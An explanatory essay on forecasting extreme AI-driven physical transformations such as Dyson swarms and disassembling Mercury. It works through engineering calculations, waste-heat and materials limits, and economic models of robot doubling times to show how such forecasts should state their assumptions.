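# How Forecasters Should Treat Scenarios in Which Advanced AI Physically Transforms Planets

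## What the scenarios claim and what a forecast of them must state

In an extreme physical-transformation scenario, advanced AI rebuilds or takes apart a physical system as large as a planet's surface, a planet or a star's surroundings. Some people who study AI professionally expect the technology for this to arrive within years of AI overtaking human scientists. Others regard the subject as science fiction. The two groups often argue about different things, because "dismantling planets" can refer to a claim about physics, a guess about machine abilities or a dated prediction.

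Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent things far faster than people can. A year or two into that process, she expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology", the latter meaning tiny, precisely built machines that can copy themselves. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes the passage as an example of a view common among people who follow AI. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they do all AI research, but it is less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to nanotechnology or starships.

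Cotra's claim is about inventing technologies, and she doesn't mention using them to take apart planets or stars. Her timeline starts when superhuman agents have taken over invention, whenever that may be. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she also gave a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She associated the fastest scenario, in which an AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the physical world almost at once, with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The path she considers most likely involves robots. AI surpasses the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, and within perhaps a year or two it controls enough machinery to make more of itself.

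### A scale of physical change

Writers group together outcomes that differ enormously in size. The table ranks five of them, with rough figures based on the Sun's output and the masses of the bodies involved.

| Step | Example | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in orbit | Satellites that run AI chips on solar power | 1 gigawatt, from about 3 square kilometres of panels |
| Automated industry across the Earth | Robot-run mines, factories and solar farms on most of the land | At most about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, several thousand times present human energy use |
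| Dyson swarm | Separate collectors around the Sun that catch 1% of its light | About 4 × 10²⁴ watts, some 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| Planetary disassembly | Machines turn most of Mercury into raw material | Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kg, or about 3 billion years of mining and harvesting at today's rate |
| Use of a star's own matter | Machines draw gas off the Sun for fuel or material | The Sun's mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kg, about 6 million Mercuries |

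Data centres in orbit fall well short of an extreme physical transformation, but they belong on the scale because people sometimes point to them as the beginning of one. Centauri Dreams' astronomy article *Megastructures* (2025) calls today's satellite constellations the very early stages of a miniature Dyson swarm around the Earth. Both consist of many separate objects in orbit, but they differ greatly in quantity. A one-gigawatt orbital data centre would have to grow about four quadrillion times to match a swarm that catches 1% of the Sun's light, so success with the data centre is very weak evidence about the swarm.

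Serious proposals for a Dyson swarm, more popularly called a Dyson sphere, use separate collectors because a solid shell around a star would be unstable. The collectors would need constant upkeep. According to calculations by the astronomer Brian Lacki, reported by Centauri Dreams, Jupiter's gravity would wreck an abandoned swarm around the Sun within several hundred thousand years.

The steps are listed in order of size, but they would not necessarily happen in that order. A swarm needs raw material, which its builders might get by taking a planet apart. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for instance, included a procedure for dismantling planets in their plan for launching self-copying probes to other galaxies.

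### Four different statements

Showing that a Dyson swarm around the Sun is physically possible requires calculations about energy, materials and orbits. It does not require any assumption about AI or about when the swarm would be built. Someone could accept that a swarm is possible and still think that nobody will ever build one.

A forecast that advanced AI could build a Dyson swarm around the Sun must state a route from present-day industry to the finished collectors, and assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what machinery they control. The nearest existing discipline is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether and how a technology that nobody can yet build could be built. Epoch AI proposes adding explicit assumptions about AI to this method. A forecaster would define one technology concretely, state what the AIs can do, and then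 estimate the time or resources they would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, on energy production after AGI.

Most claims about capability skip that work, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does so openly. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page that accompanies the book, calls the particular technologies in the book's story speculative. It says the easier prediction is that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits. That may be right, but a forecaster who knows where a limit lies still doesn't know how long it would take to reach it.

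*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that superhuman AI could develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes in about five years, "maybe more, maybe less". It assumes that another 500 years of human progress would bring at least these technologies, and that AI would work 100 times faster. Dividing 500 by 100 is correct only if every part of the work speeds up that much. Suppose a tenth of the 500 years is spent waiting for experiments to finish and equipment to arrive, and AI cannot shorten the wait. Those 50 years remain, the other 450 shrink to four and a half, and the total is about 55 years. Someone defending the five-year estimate could reply that AIs would run experiments in parallel and need fewer of them. The disagreement is then about how much of the work AI cannot speed up, which people can investigate for one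 technology at a time.

The claim that someone would choose to build a Dyson swarm around the Sun needs evidence about the aims of the AI systems and whoever controls them, the laws and rivals that might stop the project, and the other uses for the same resources. Engineering cannot settle any of this. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage at which removing people from the whole chain of AI production, from chips to power plants, would raise output. By then, she argues, people would be worse than useless at bringing about any measurable physical result, including terraforming a planet (remaking its surface and climate). Her argument is about who could terraform a planet, and she does not say that anyone would choose to.

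The last statement is "By the end of 2060 a Dyson swarm will capture 1% of the Sun's light." It can come true only if the swarm is physically possible, its builders are capable of building it, and they decide to. It therefore cannot be more probable than any of the other statements, and will usually be much less probable. Forecasting it also requires evidence about timing, which the other statements do not need. In the *Most Important Century* series on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually. He argues separately that this could happen soon if human minds can be copied, because copying them could set off an explosion in productivity. A reader who accepts the first argument but doubts the second has no reason to expect such expansion this century.

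### What a usable forecast states

Much of what people read about these outcomes comes as a scenario, a connected story of one possible future. *AI 2027*, the best-known recent example, tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible while acknowledging that this means depicting one future of many. A note added in November 2025 explains that its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median, the date by which they gave AGI even odds, was somewhat later. Without such a note, readers cannot work out a probability from a story, however detailed it is.

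A forecast that others can use and check names an event, a date by which it happens, any condition it depends on, a probability, and a way to tell whether it came true. The condition is the hardest part to specify here, because nearly every claim about planets and swarms assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and definitions of AGI differ. Broadly, AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's definition is AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

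Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a 2024 panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven of the ten panellists thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked about the tension, some panellists switched to a much weaker definition and said that AGI had more or less arrived. A forecast of the form "if AGI arrives, then…" would have meant two different things within that conversation.

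Cotra's remedy, proposed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, is a milestone that depends less on wording. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AIs and their robots could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to run the power plants, mine the quartz and make the chips. This test is demanding, but two people who disagree about it will at least be disagreeing about the same thing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, disagree about when AI will meet it. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the probability below 10% within twenty.

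A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) is dated as an estimate but still a good example of such a forecast, because it clearly defines the start and end of the period it estimates. Davidson assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100 and estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them. He put the probability at about 10% for less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten, and said that these numbers were not robust.

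A forecast about a planet can take the same form: "If a self-sufficient AI population exists by the end of 2035, there is a probability *p* that machines will have removed more than half of Mercury's mass by the end of 2060." Tracking a spacecraft as it flies past Mercury would show whether this had happened, because the planet's pull on the craft depends on its mass. Since *p* is conditional, a forecaster who sets it at 5% and gives the condition a 40% chance is giving the outcome only a 2% chance of happening by that route.

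These forecasts can be harder to check than ordinary ones because some of the outcomes might leave no people to do it. A useful standard from Cotra's post on automation is a physical goal that one could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether it had happened. "Most of Mercury is gone" meets that standard, but "the world has become unrecognisable" does not. Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 until then, so forecasters also need earlier events to watch. When asked what she would watch, Cotra said that on the robot route she would want to learn more about robots' sense of touch and physical limits, starting with whether their hands are good and, if not, why.

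### Starting estimates and speeds

Dates for these outcomes usually depend on a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Cotra gave Lee a simple example in which factories make 1,000 capable humanoid robots in one year, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the year after. Twenty such doublings bring annual output to about a billion. That takes 20 years if output doubles every year and 20 months if it doubles every month, so the forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Lee agreed that manufacturing follows a predictable curve once it gets going, but he objected that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is not worth building in quantity, and that nobody can predict well when engineers will fix such problems.

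The other common starting point is a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies serve as a first estimate for a new case. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra traced much of the disagreement about AI to a choice between two reference classes. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew at about 2% a year through electrification, television and computers. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up; she puts it at perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. An economy doubles in about 35 years at the modern rate and in about 700 at the ancient one. As the first group points out, the older record depends on much shakier data, but both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth rates a great deal. Epoch AI warns of "reference class tennis" and gives the example of fruit flies, whose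 populations can double in days. The example shows that physical things can multiply very fast, but it is weak evidence that factories will.

### Two possible errors

A forecaster who includes these outcomes may make speculation look more precise than it is. Cotra herself notes that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. If the definition alone can change the forecast that much, a figure such as 3.7% for planetary disassembly by 2060 is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Readers may still take it for a measurement, and it may influence spending or policy.

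Leaving these outcomes out also has a downside. A forecast spreads probability over everything that might happen, so a forecaster who omits planetary disassembly because it sounds strange has in effect assigned it zero probability. Anyone who relies on that forecast will prepare for a narrower range of futures than the evidence supports, without knowing that the forecaster narrowed it for that reason.

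According to Cotra, who leans towards the faster side, each camp also has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Sceptics say that people have always expected the next invention to speed everything up, and have always been mistaken. Their opponents say that people always assume some bottleneck will hold growth down, but that the specific bottlenecks turn out on inspection to be too weak to hold it near 2%. Neither explanation includes a probability, but Lee did give some, although he found the question hard to quantify. Besides his figure of less than 10% within twenty years, he gave a median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes.

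## Engineering calculations of dismantling a planet

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could keep themselves running on Earth. Dismantling a planet is a far bigger job, and much of the debate about it goes back to a few pages in *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, who were then at Oxford University. They ask whether a civilisation like ours could send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. With small probes, even their most demanding case uses only about six hours of the Sun's output. They propose dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm that would collect this energy.

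### The plan for Mercury

Mercury is close to the Sun, and the paper estimates that about 70% of it is metal, mainly iron or iron oxides. Lifting a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes about nine megajoules, roughly a seventh of the energy needed on Earth. The collectors would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere would have an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area would be 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, because most of the swarm would be mirrors made of very thin film on a frame of struts. The mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

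The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines and mass drivers, electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Factories turn the material into collectors, the collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the extra power launches more material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on a collector arrives as usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and losses. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and turning it into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.

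These assumptions lead to such fast growth because each square metre of collector can power the launch of enough material to make hundreds more. A square metre receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight and delivers 3,000 watts of power, of which 300 are available for launching material. That is enough to lift a kilogram about every eight hours, or about 5,300 kilograms over five years. Half of that material is usable, and it makes nearly 700 square metres of new collector.

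In the paper's simulation, power rises in five-year steps that gradually merge into a smooth curve. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the final four years. The five years is the delay before a new collector starts work, though people who discuss the paper online often mistake it for the doubling time. Over a period that long, each working collector supplies the energy to build hundreds more, so the total collector area doubles about every eight months. If the delay fell to six months, the same equations would give a schedule of five or six years. Efficiency affects the schedule much less, since collectors half as efficient would add only four or five years.

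One forum commenter who rebuilt the model reports a construction time of about 36 years and says that the original omits the resources needed to refine materials and build infrastructure. That time is consistent with the paper, because the last material to leave Mercury needs another five years to become working collectors. The commenter is half right about the omissions, because the nine tenths of the power not used to lift material covers the energy for refining. But the paper does not account separately for the mines, refineries, launchers and factories, and assumes that they keep pace with the power supply.

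The schedule also has no calendar start date. Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-copying machines as technologies that people could plausibly have "over the next few millennia", and the 31 years start once those technologies exist. In a talk five years later, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) guessed that people could build the first square kilometre of panels in about 15 years if the whole world wanted to. He called the 31-year schedule "completely unrealistic" because it was too slow, and thought dismantling Mercury would take 15 years or less. All of these estimates depend on what he called the main assumption, that the loop closes, meaning that the mines, factories and collectors together produce everything needed to make more of themselves. Mercury can be taken apart in a reasonable time only if the loop closes, and a closed loop can do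 it even if it is inefficient.

### Why growth decides the answer

Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the minimum energy needed to pull all its matter apart against its own gravity, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 80 minutes, while humanity would take about three billion years to use it at its present rate. Quoting only one of these figures can make the project sound easy or absurd. Neither is an estimate of how long the project would take, because the builders would start with something like humanity's present supply and end with a noticeable share of the Sun's output. The duration depends on how fast they increase their energy supply.

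The same is true of mass. Suppose the builders start with a million tonnes (10⁹ kilograms) of machinery on Mercury. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, about 330 trillion times as much. Doubling the machinery 48 times nearly covers that gap, since 2⁴⁸ is about 280 trillion. The table shows how long 48 doublings take at different speeds.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 48 doublings |
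|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A fast case that some forecasters consider plausible | 4 years |
| 8 months | Implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions | 32 years |
| 1 year | A round number for comparison | 48 years |
| 23 years | The world economy, growing at about 3% a year | About 1,100 years |
| 500 years | A self-copying space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 | 24,000 years |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued this way in forum discussions. He assumed a seed of 10⁹ kilograms that doubles every month, arrived at about four years, and noted that this ignores limits such as getting rid of heat. To support the doubling time, he said from memory that grass doubles in about a month and that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars every year. Another participant replied that there was an 80% chance that known physics rules out machines that copy themselves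 fast enough to build a Dyson swarm.

Neither of them could cite a design. Some bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, so physics allows very fast copying, but bacteria do it in warm water full of nutrients. Mercury is bare rock in a vacuum, without the soil, air and rain that grass has. Freitas's probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe as extraordinarily conservative, is a worked-out design for space. It takes 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel slowly. A proof that month-long doubling is impossible would have to identify the physical limit that prevents it, and no such limit was given with the 80% figure. Estimating how fast an automated industry on Earth could double requires economic models and factory data.

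### Waste heat on Mercury

Bradbury, whose unpublished work inspired the Mercury calculation, once proposed a much faster schedule of 11 days, which he defended in a mailing-list post (*SPACE*, 1999). Eugene Leitl had objected that Mercury is already hot for machines and that much more incoming power would make it intolerable. Bradbury replied in *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999) that the problem depends on how efficiently the machines turn incoming power into useful work, because only the remainder becomes heat.

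The 2013 schedule has the same problem in its last four years. If most of Mercury leaves in that time, launching it takes on the order of 10²² watts. In the plan, refining and losses take nine times as much. If all of that larger amount became heat at the surface, the surface would have to reach roughly 12,000 kelvin to radiate it away, about twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Refining the material in orbit would move much of the heat elsewhere. But if the launchers wasted only 1% of the energy they used, the ground would still settle at over 2,200 kelvin, above iron's melting point of about 1,800 kelvin.

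*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, estimates how long disassembly would take if heat limited the rate. Mercury's main materials melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at 3,000 kelvin or less. The post estimates that the builders would reach maximum heat after about two decades and that finishing would take decades to millennia longer than the 31 years in the paper. A simple check supports the upper part of that range. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury's whole surface radiates about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, and radiating energy equal to the planet's binding energy at that rate would take more than 800 years.

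That check assumes that all the energy used to lift rock must leave the surface as heat. In a good launcher, most of the energy leaves with the rock, and hot rock would carry away extra heat, perhaps a megajoule per kilogram for every 1,000 degrees of warming. The 800 years are therefore not a firm minimum. But they do show that the last few doublings, which move nearly all the mass, cannot simply continue at the rate of the first forty. Anyone defending the 31-year figure has to explain how the heat would be removed.

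Mirrors and lenses alone cannot heat a target beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, so some critics have argued that the plan breaks the laws of thermodynamics. But the plan's collectors first convert sunlight into another form of energy and then beam it, discarding some heat in space, which allows a much more concentrated beam. The objection about cooling Mercury still applies.

### Waste heat on Earth

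On Earth the limit is much tighter, because living things have to survive it. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines an extreme case in which tiny self-copying robots turn the biosphere into more robots. If each robot copies itself in 100 seconds and nothing slows the process, a single robot and its copies could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours.

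Freitas then added the heat. A planet radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so for any chosen temperature the Earth can get rid of a fixed amount of heat beyond what it receives from the Sun. In his notation, the shortest possible time for the last doubling is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature, P the power of absorbed sunlight, ε a number close to 1 for how well the surface radiates, and σ a physical constant. He assumed that building a kilogram of robot releases about 100 megajoules. If the robots are to warm the Earth by no more than about 4°C, the conversion takes around 20 months.

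The calculation also shows that a doubling time may not stay constant as the robots multiply. With a temperature limit of 300 kelvin (27°C), robots that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach the limit when their mass is only 0.001% of the biosphere's. They need about 17 more doublings to match the biosphere's mass. At the original speed those would take half an hour, but under the heat limit each takes about twice as long as the one before, for a total of about seven months.

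The 20-month result depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. If the robots could build themselves with a thousandth of that heat, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thinks may be possible in principle, the time would shrink to less than a day. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a mailing-list reply (McCluskey, 2000), disputed the assumption that all of the heat would slow the robots. Freitas's figures give this objection some support, since the oceans could absorb the heat from burning the entire biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the robots would be on plants, so the heat would first have to reach the oceans.

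Industry that keeps running cannot avoid the problem this way, because it adds heat every year. Freitas's formula implies that about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat would cause 4°C of warming. That is about 500 times present human energy use, or nine doublings, and greenhouse gases would make the real limit lower. Solar panels add less heat than reactors, because much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes the same ceiling as the "Kelvin Limit", one of five limits that Nachtrieb and Smith identify on the growth of AI data centres. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models planets whose energy use keeps growing exponentially and finds that they eventually lose their liquid water.

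An economy that doubled every month would grow about 500-fold in nine months. Industry growing that fast would therefore have to move into space early, or its owners would have to accept a much hotter Earth. Forecasters who predict automated industry across the Earth's surface should say which they assume.

### Materials, launchers and copying errors

Machines that copy themselves can multiply only as fast as they obtain their scarcest essential ingredient. Freitas compared the elements in published nanorobot designs with those in living things and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to need, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, which would lengthen a doubling time of one month to more than three years. Engineers could avoid some shortages by choosing other materials, as Freitas noted for phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

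Armstrong and Sandberg accept that some elements may have to come from somewhere other than Mercury. Sandberg described a fallback in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He said the two had considered a "steampunk" swarm, in which iron mirrors focus sunlight on boilers and turbines, so it would not need a large supply of the elements in solar cells.

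This is a good answer for the collectors, but the machines that mine, launch and assemble them would still need computers, sensors, bearings and lubricants. If just one billionth of the final mass had to be imported from Earth, that would be 3.3 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, about three years of everything that people now mine and harvest. Engineers call a system's ability to make all of its own parts from local materials "materials closure". Sandberg told MIRI that better designs with this property would be useful, and that the classic NASA study of a self-copying lunar factory was "ancient by now". Such designs would also give firmer figures for the size of the first seed and the time it takes to copy itself.

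Mercury's surface area limits how fast material can be launched. In the last four years of the 2013 schedule, the planet loses about 2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, or some 27 kilograms from every square metre of its surface, while machines also dig, sort and move the rock. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that sheer scale is no obstacle when machines can build more machines holds only until the machines run out of ground to stand on, after which the rate stops doubling. At one kilogram per second from every square metre, which would still be an extraordinary rate, removing Mercury would take about 140 years.

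Copying errors also slow growth. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) discuss scaling up a design for a molecular assembler and name the error rate as perhaps the most significant limit on its size. A larger machine takes more steps to copy, so a perfect copy is less likely. If each step fails once in a million tries, a machine that takes a million steps to copy comes out perfect only 37% of the time, and one that takes ten million almost never does. Factories can inspect and repair their products, so errors need not stop the process. But if half of all copies are scrapped, the machinery grows by 50% per cycle instead of 100%, and covering the same range takes 82 cycles instead of 48.

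### Asteroids as an easier source

Several of these difficulties come from assuming that the material must come from a planet. Armstrong said in 2018 that builders would probably use large asteroids instead. He described using Mercury as the cautious assumption because it allows for thick collectors and ordinary materials. With better materials, he said, builders would not need the planet.

The 2013 paper's own figures support the same conclusion. The expected film is about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and a full sphere of iron film that thin would weigh about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, not counting struts and engines. That is a thousandth of Mercury's mass and roughly a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes about a seventieth of the energy needed on Mercury. However, sunlight is about 50 times weaker at Ceres than at Mercury,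 so the first stages would have less power, and the material would have to travel a long way to reach a tight orbit around the Sun.

A forecaster should therefore give Dyson swarms and planetary disassembly separate probabilities. Builders who want energy could finish a swarm and leave every planet intact. They would need another reason to disassemble a planet, such as a use for its mass or a shortage of suitable asteroids.

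### What exploratory engineering can establish

Armstrong and Sandberg describe their method as exploratory engineering. They write that seeing that a machine is possible under current physics is "the easy part", while estimating when, how and whether anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task". They address the harder task by assuming that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can also be automated.

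The example for the first assumption is an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, in effect a large solar-powered factory for making more acorns. It shows that self-copying machinery can start very small. But an acorn grows in an environment that other organisms prepared over hundreds of millions of years, so it is weaker evidence about machines on bare rock. The second assumption matters more, because it would let machines make more machines without human labor. People have automated many separate tasks, but no one has yet automated an entire industry from the mine to the finished machine.

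A design does not have to be good to show that something is possible. Sandberg told MIRI that the parts only have to work well enough to fit the overall plan, and that a crude swarm of boilers would do. That crudeness would matter a great deal to someone estimating a date. Engineering calculations can show that a method is possible under known physics, and sometimes that one is impossible, but not whether anyone will try it or when they would begin. Their estimate of the project's length is only as reliable as the assumed build time.

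### Adding assumptions about AI

In July 2026, Epoch AI published a proposal to add explicit assumptions about AI to this method. The first step is to define one technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to fix the assumptions about AI, for example that an AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip. The third is to estimate the time or resources needed, and to vary the assumptions to see how the answer changes.

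For Mercury, the first step could specify a swarm that catches 1% of the Sun's light. Under the 2013 assumptions, this swarm would be ready only about four years before the complete one, because growing from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings. For the second step, Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation but never say how many AIs there are or how fast they work. AIs that think 100 times faster than people might design a refinery in days and considerably shorten the five-year build time. They would not change the energy needed to lift a kilogram, the rate at which hot rock cools or the 88 days that Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. An estimate in the third step would have to treat the quantities that faster AIs might change separately from those they would not.

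One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already done the work it proposes. It replies that they have mostly not done it in this way. Some, including Epoch AI itself, have studied economic measures such as GDP, which may reveal little about particular technologies. Knowing that AGI had made the world economy a hundred times larger might not tell us whether anyone had reached the stars. Epoch AI notes that measured GDP growth could fall even while machines were automating everything. The Mercury paper also supports the reply, since it gives a detailed engineering route but almost no account of the AI. Damon Binder's work on solar power after AGI covers both, but only for energy production, a much smaller subject than a swarm.

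Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such calculations to be useful. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could get one there and that gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around the world, about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point and that the failures might look much worse, so the examples can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do show what a good result looks like, since Tsiolkovsky's calculation identified which fuels would work without predicting the year.

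The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. This holds if both groups have the same machines, materials and permission to use them. It doesn't limit what the smarter AIs could do, though. They might find a quicker way to take Mercury apart even if the expert-level AIs would need 200 years. Someone who expects them to should say which part of the 200 years greater intelligence could remove, whether design work, building the first factories or waiting for the planet to cool.

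## Economic models of how fast automated industry could grow

The engineering plans for Mercury assume how long their machines take to build. On Earth, factories already make machines and governments record what those factories use and produce, so researchers have some data for estimating how fast automated industry could grow. In most of their estimates, the early doublings each take between several months and a few years, while today's world economy takes about 23 years to double. Some researchers expect later doublings to take only days or weeks, but they have much less data for that.

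### Why labour holds growth back

Output depends on capital (machines, tools and buildings), labour and ideas. In theory, doubling the capital and labour would at least double output, because the new workers could run a copy of every existing factory. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, explains that output should more than double, because the extra workers also produce more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In practice, investors can order more machines but not more workers.

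Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the case that AI would remove this limit and speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They identified three drivers: investors could keep enlarging an AI workforce, which would bring back increasing returns; that workforce could expand very fast; and automating many tasks within a short period would cause a jump in output. The jump would end once the tasks were automated, but the expanding workforce could raise the growth rate for much longer. They weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and called their assessment tentative.

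The researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to physical industry in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, starting with energy. Between 5 and 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply more than a million watts per person. A human brain uses 20 watts and a human body 100, so machines as efficient as biology could give each person the equivalent of 50,000 brains, or 10,000 robots of human size. How soon the economy could grow that large would depend on how fast the machines could copy themselves.

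Shulman also answered the objection that computers have improved enormously without speeding up economic growth. He replied that they can still do only a small share of the economy's tasks. Historically, each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace people in every kind of work, so forecasters could track this figure.

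### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out how today's factories could lead to very fast growth. In an industrial explosion, physical production accelerates rapidly once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. They expect this to start after AI has taken over most thinking work, because physical tasks are more varied and the data for learning them is expensive to collect.

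At first, AI would direct human workers. It could watch them through phone cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and reorganise whole factories. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot would need to copy itself, as long as the factories together could produce every part. Finally, tiny machines would build things at the scale of atoms, because small things can be built faster than large ones.

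| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold | Data on wages and productivity, plus a guess about people changing jobs |
| Robots start to build robots | Their number doubles in about a year | US manufacturing accounts and robot prices, adjusted by judgment |
| Robots become cheaper to make | Growth rate doubles after one to five doublings | Cost trends in other industries, with little data on robots |
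| Top speed | Doublings take days or weeks | Fruit flies and rats |

Davidson and Hadshar get the tenfold gain by multiplying three smaller ones. They estimate that better instructions would make the average worker about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management would triple output, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. The product is 12, which they round to 10. According to a forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this gain could happen within a few years.

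The factor of three for management may be too high. Binder's article series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Using 1.5 instead of 3 would halve the total gain. Much of the difference between plants comes from location, pricing and measurement error, which better management cannot fix. Office workers who moved to factories would also need machines, which would have to be built first.

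### How soon robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had used all of that output to build more factories, they would have doubled their buildings and equipment in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think that very capable AI managers could cut this time by a factor of two to four, and they settle on an estimate of a year or less.

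Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's speed would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots would also mean building new factories, which normally takes one or two years, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

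Both methods give an initial doubling time of about a year, but they rely on large adjustments that nobody has measured. Davidson and Hadshar conclude in one place that the doubling time is "on the order of a year" and in another that it is a few years. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

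### From a year to a few days

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to multiply faster as they become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time production doubles. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar found only one estimate of this rate for robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data.

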